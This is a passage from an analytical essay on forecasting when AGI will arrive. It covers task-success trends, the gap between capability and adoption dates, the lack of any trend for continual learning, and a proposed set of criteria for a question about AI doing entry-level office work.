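Forecasts can also look more opposed than they are because they require different quality of work. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers evaluate AI's work on more than 6,000 text-based tasks. Success on tasks that take people about an hour and a half rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, models will succeed at most such tasks 88–97% of the time by 2030. But success here means "minimally sufficient" work, not work better than a top professional's, so this projection and the experts' forecast of 2050 could both be right.

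The forecast date also depends on whether the criterion is what AI can do or what people use it for. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives a 50% chance that by 2034 AI will be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives only a 50% chance that AI will be doing half of those jobs within ten years of that point. His forecast dates for capability and use could thus be a decade apart, even though both reflect the same beliefs about progress.

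The forecast date also depends heavily on forecasters' beliefs. According to Sarma and colleagues, Metaculus's median for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. That 37-year change on one site is almost twice the difference between the experts' two dates. Forecasters also disagree when the criteria are identical. The few traders on Manifold's copy of the harder Metaculus question expected 2036, a different date from Metaculus's own.

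Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. While the Forecasting Research Institute's panel was still answering, METR published a result already in the range the panel's members expected for the end of 2026. These findings are a reason to move the software dates earlier, but they are weaker evidence about abilities METR doesn't test, such as learning from use.

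### Forecasting an ability that has no trend

Forecasters can extrapolate METR's time horizons because the measurements go back years. Christian Henning's essay *Continual Learning* argues that forecasters can't do the same for learning. GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage in the psychometric test, and a series of zeros gives them no trend to extrapolate. Henning concludes that if continual learning is necessary for general intelligence, any confident date for AGI is an illusion.

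In Henning's view, even a rising memory score would not be enough to forecast continual learning, which also requires a system to refine what it knows, generalise from it and adapt to a changing world.

His argument is a good reason to doubt confident dates, but a score of zero doesn't mean an ability is far away. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from almost zero to over 60% in six months, which nobody could have inferred from the first results. A missing trend should widen the range of plausible dates in both directions, so it doesn't favor a late date over an early one.

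The premise of zero progress is also out of date if notes and saved conversations count as learning. But the 2026 tests don't yet show a trend that a forecaster could extend to AGI. EdgeBench's doubling time applies only within a task, the newest model on Continual Learning Bench did not gain the most, and Epoch AI's results come from a single game.

To establish a usable trend, researchers would need to give several generations of models the same test of lasting learning, preferably with human scores for comparison. Until they do, forecasts of learning from use will depend mostly on judgement.

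In his June 2025 essay, Patel put even odds on AI doing his small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, including chasing missing invoices. His date for AI that learns on the job as easily and quickly as a person, in any white-collar work, was 2032. The four-year difference is one person's estimate of how much longer learning will take than a long, messy task that mainly needs autonomy. Alexander doesn't give a separate date for learning, but he lists it among the reasons AGI might come later than he expects, since "hackish scratchpads" may not be enough.

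Many researchers seem willing to give an early date even though they think something fundamental is missing. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes an October survey of 103 researchers by Cybernews. The survey defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was trained for. About 22% thought AGI already existed, and another 44% expected it within five years. But 52% thought reaching it required a fundamental breakthrough. At least 19 people must therefore have given one of the two early answers and also thought a breakthrough was necessary. They either expected the breakthrough within five years or thought it had already happened.

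### A question that includes learning

A better question would state how much help the system may have, how reliable it must be, how long it may spend learning and what software may surround the model. For illustration, it might ask when an AI system will first do the work of an employee with six months' experience in most office occupations. The conditions could be:

- Work: After the developer submits the system, an independent panel draws 20 office occupations at random. The system must pass in at least 16.
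- Autonomy: The system gets the same briefs, files and feedback as a new employee, and may ask colleagues the same kinds of questions. Nobody else may correct its work or restart it.
- Reliability: Reviewers who don't know whether a person or an AI did the work must accept at least 90% of its assignments in the last 30 days.
- Learning period: The system spends 180 days in each job, and some of the rules change halfway through. In the last 30 days, a fresh copy attempts the same assignments, and the experienced copy must do better.
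- Harness: Notes, memory software and weight updates are all allowed. The developer must fix the software in advance and use the same version in every job.

Small changes to these conditions can change whether a system passes. Of the two invented bookkeeping systems, B, which improves steadily, would average about 85% over the last 30 of 180 days and fail. If the learning period were 20 days longer, B would average about 91% and pass in this occupation. A, which stays at 80%, would fail either way, but it would pass if the question required only 80% reliability and left out the comparison with a fresh copy.

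That comparison makes learning from use a defining criterion. It would exclude even a system that did every job perfectly from the first day, because experience couldn't improve its score. Forecasters who consider learning only an indicator should therefore leave the comparison out. A survey could ask the same people for a date with the comparison and a date without it, and the difference would show how much requiring AGI to learn changes their forecast.
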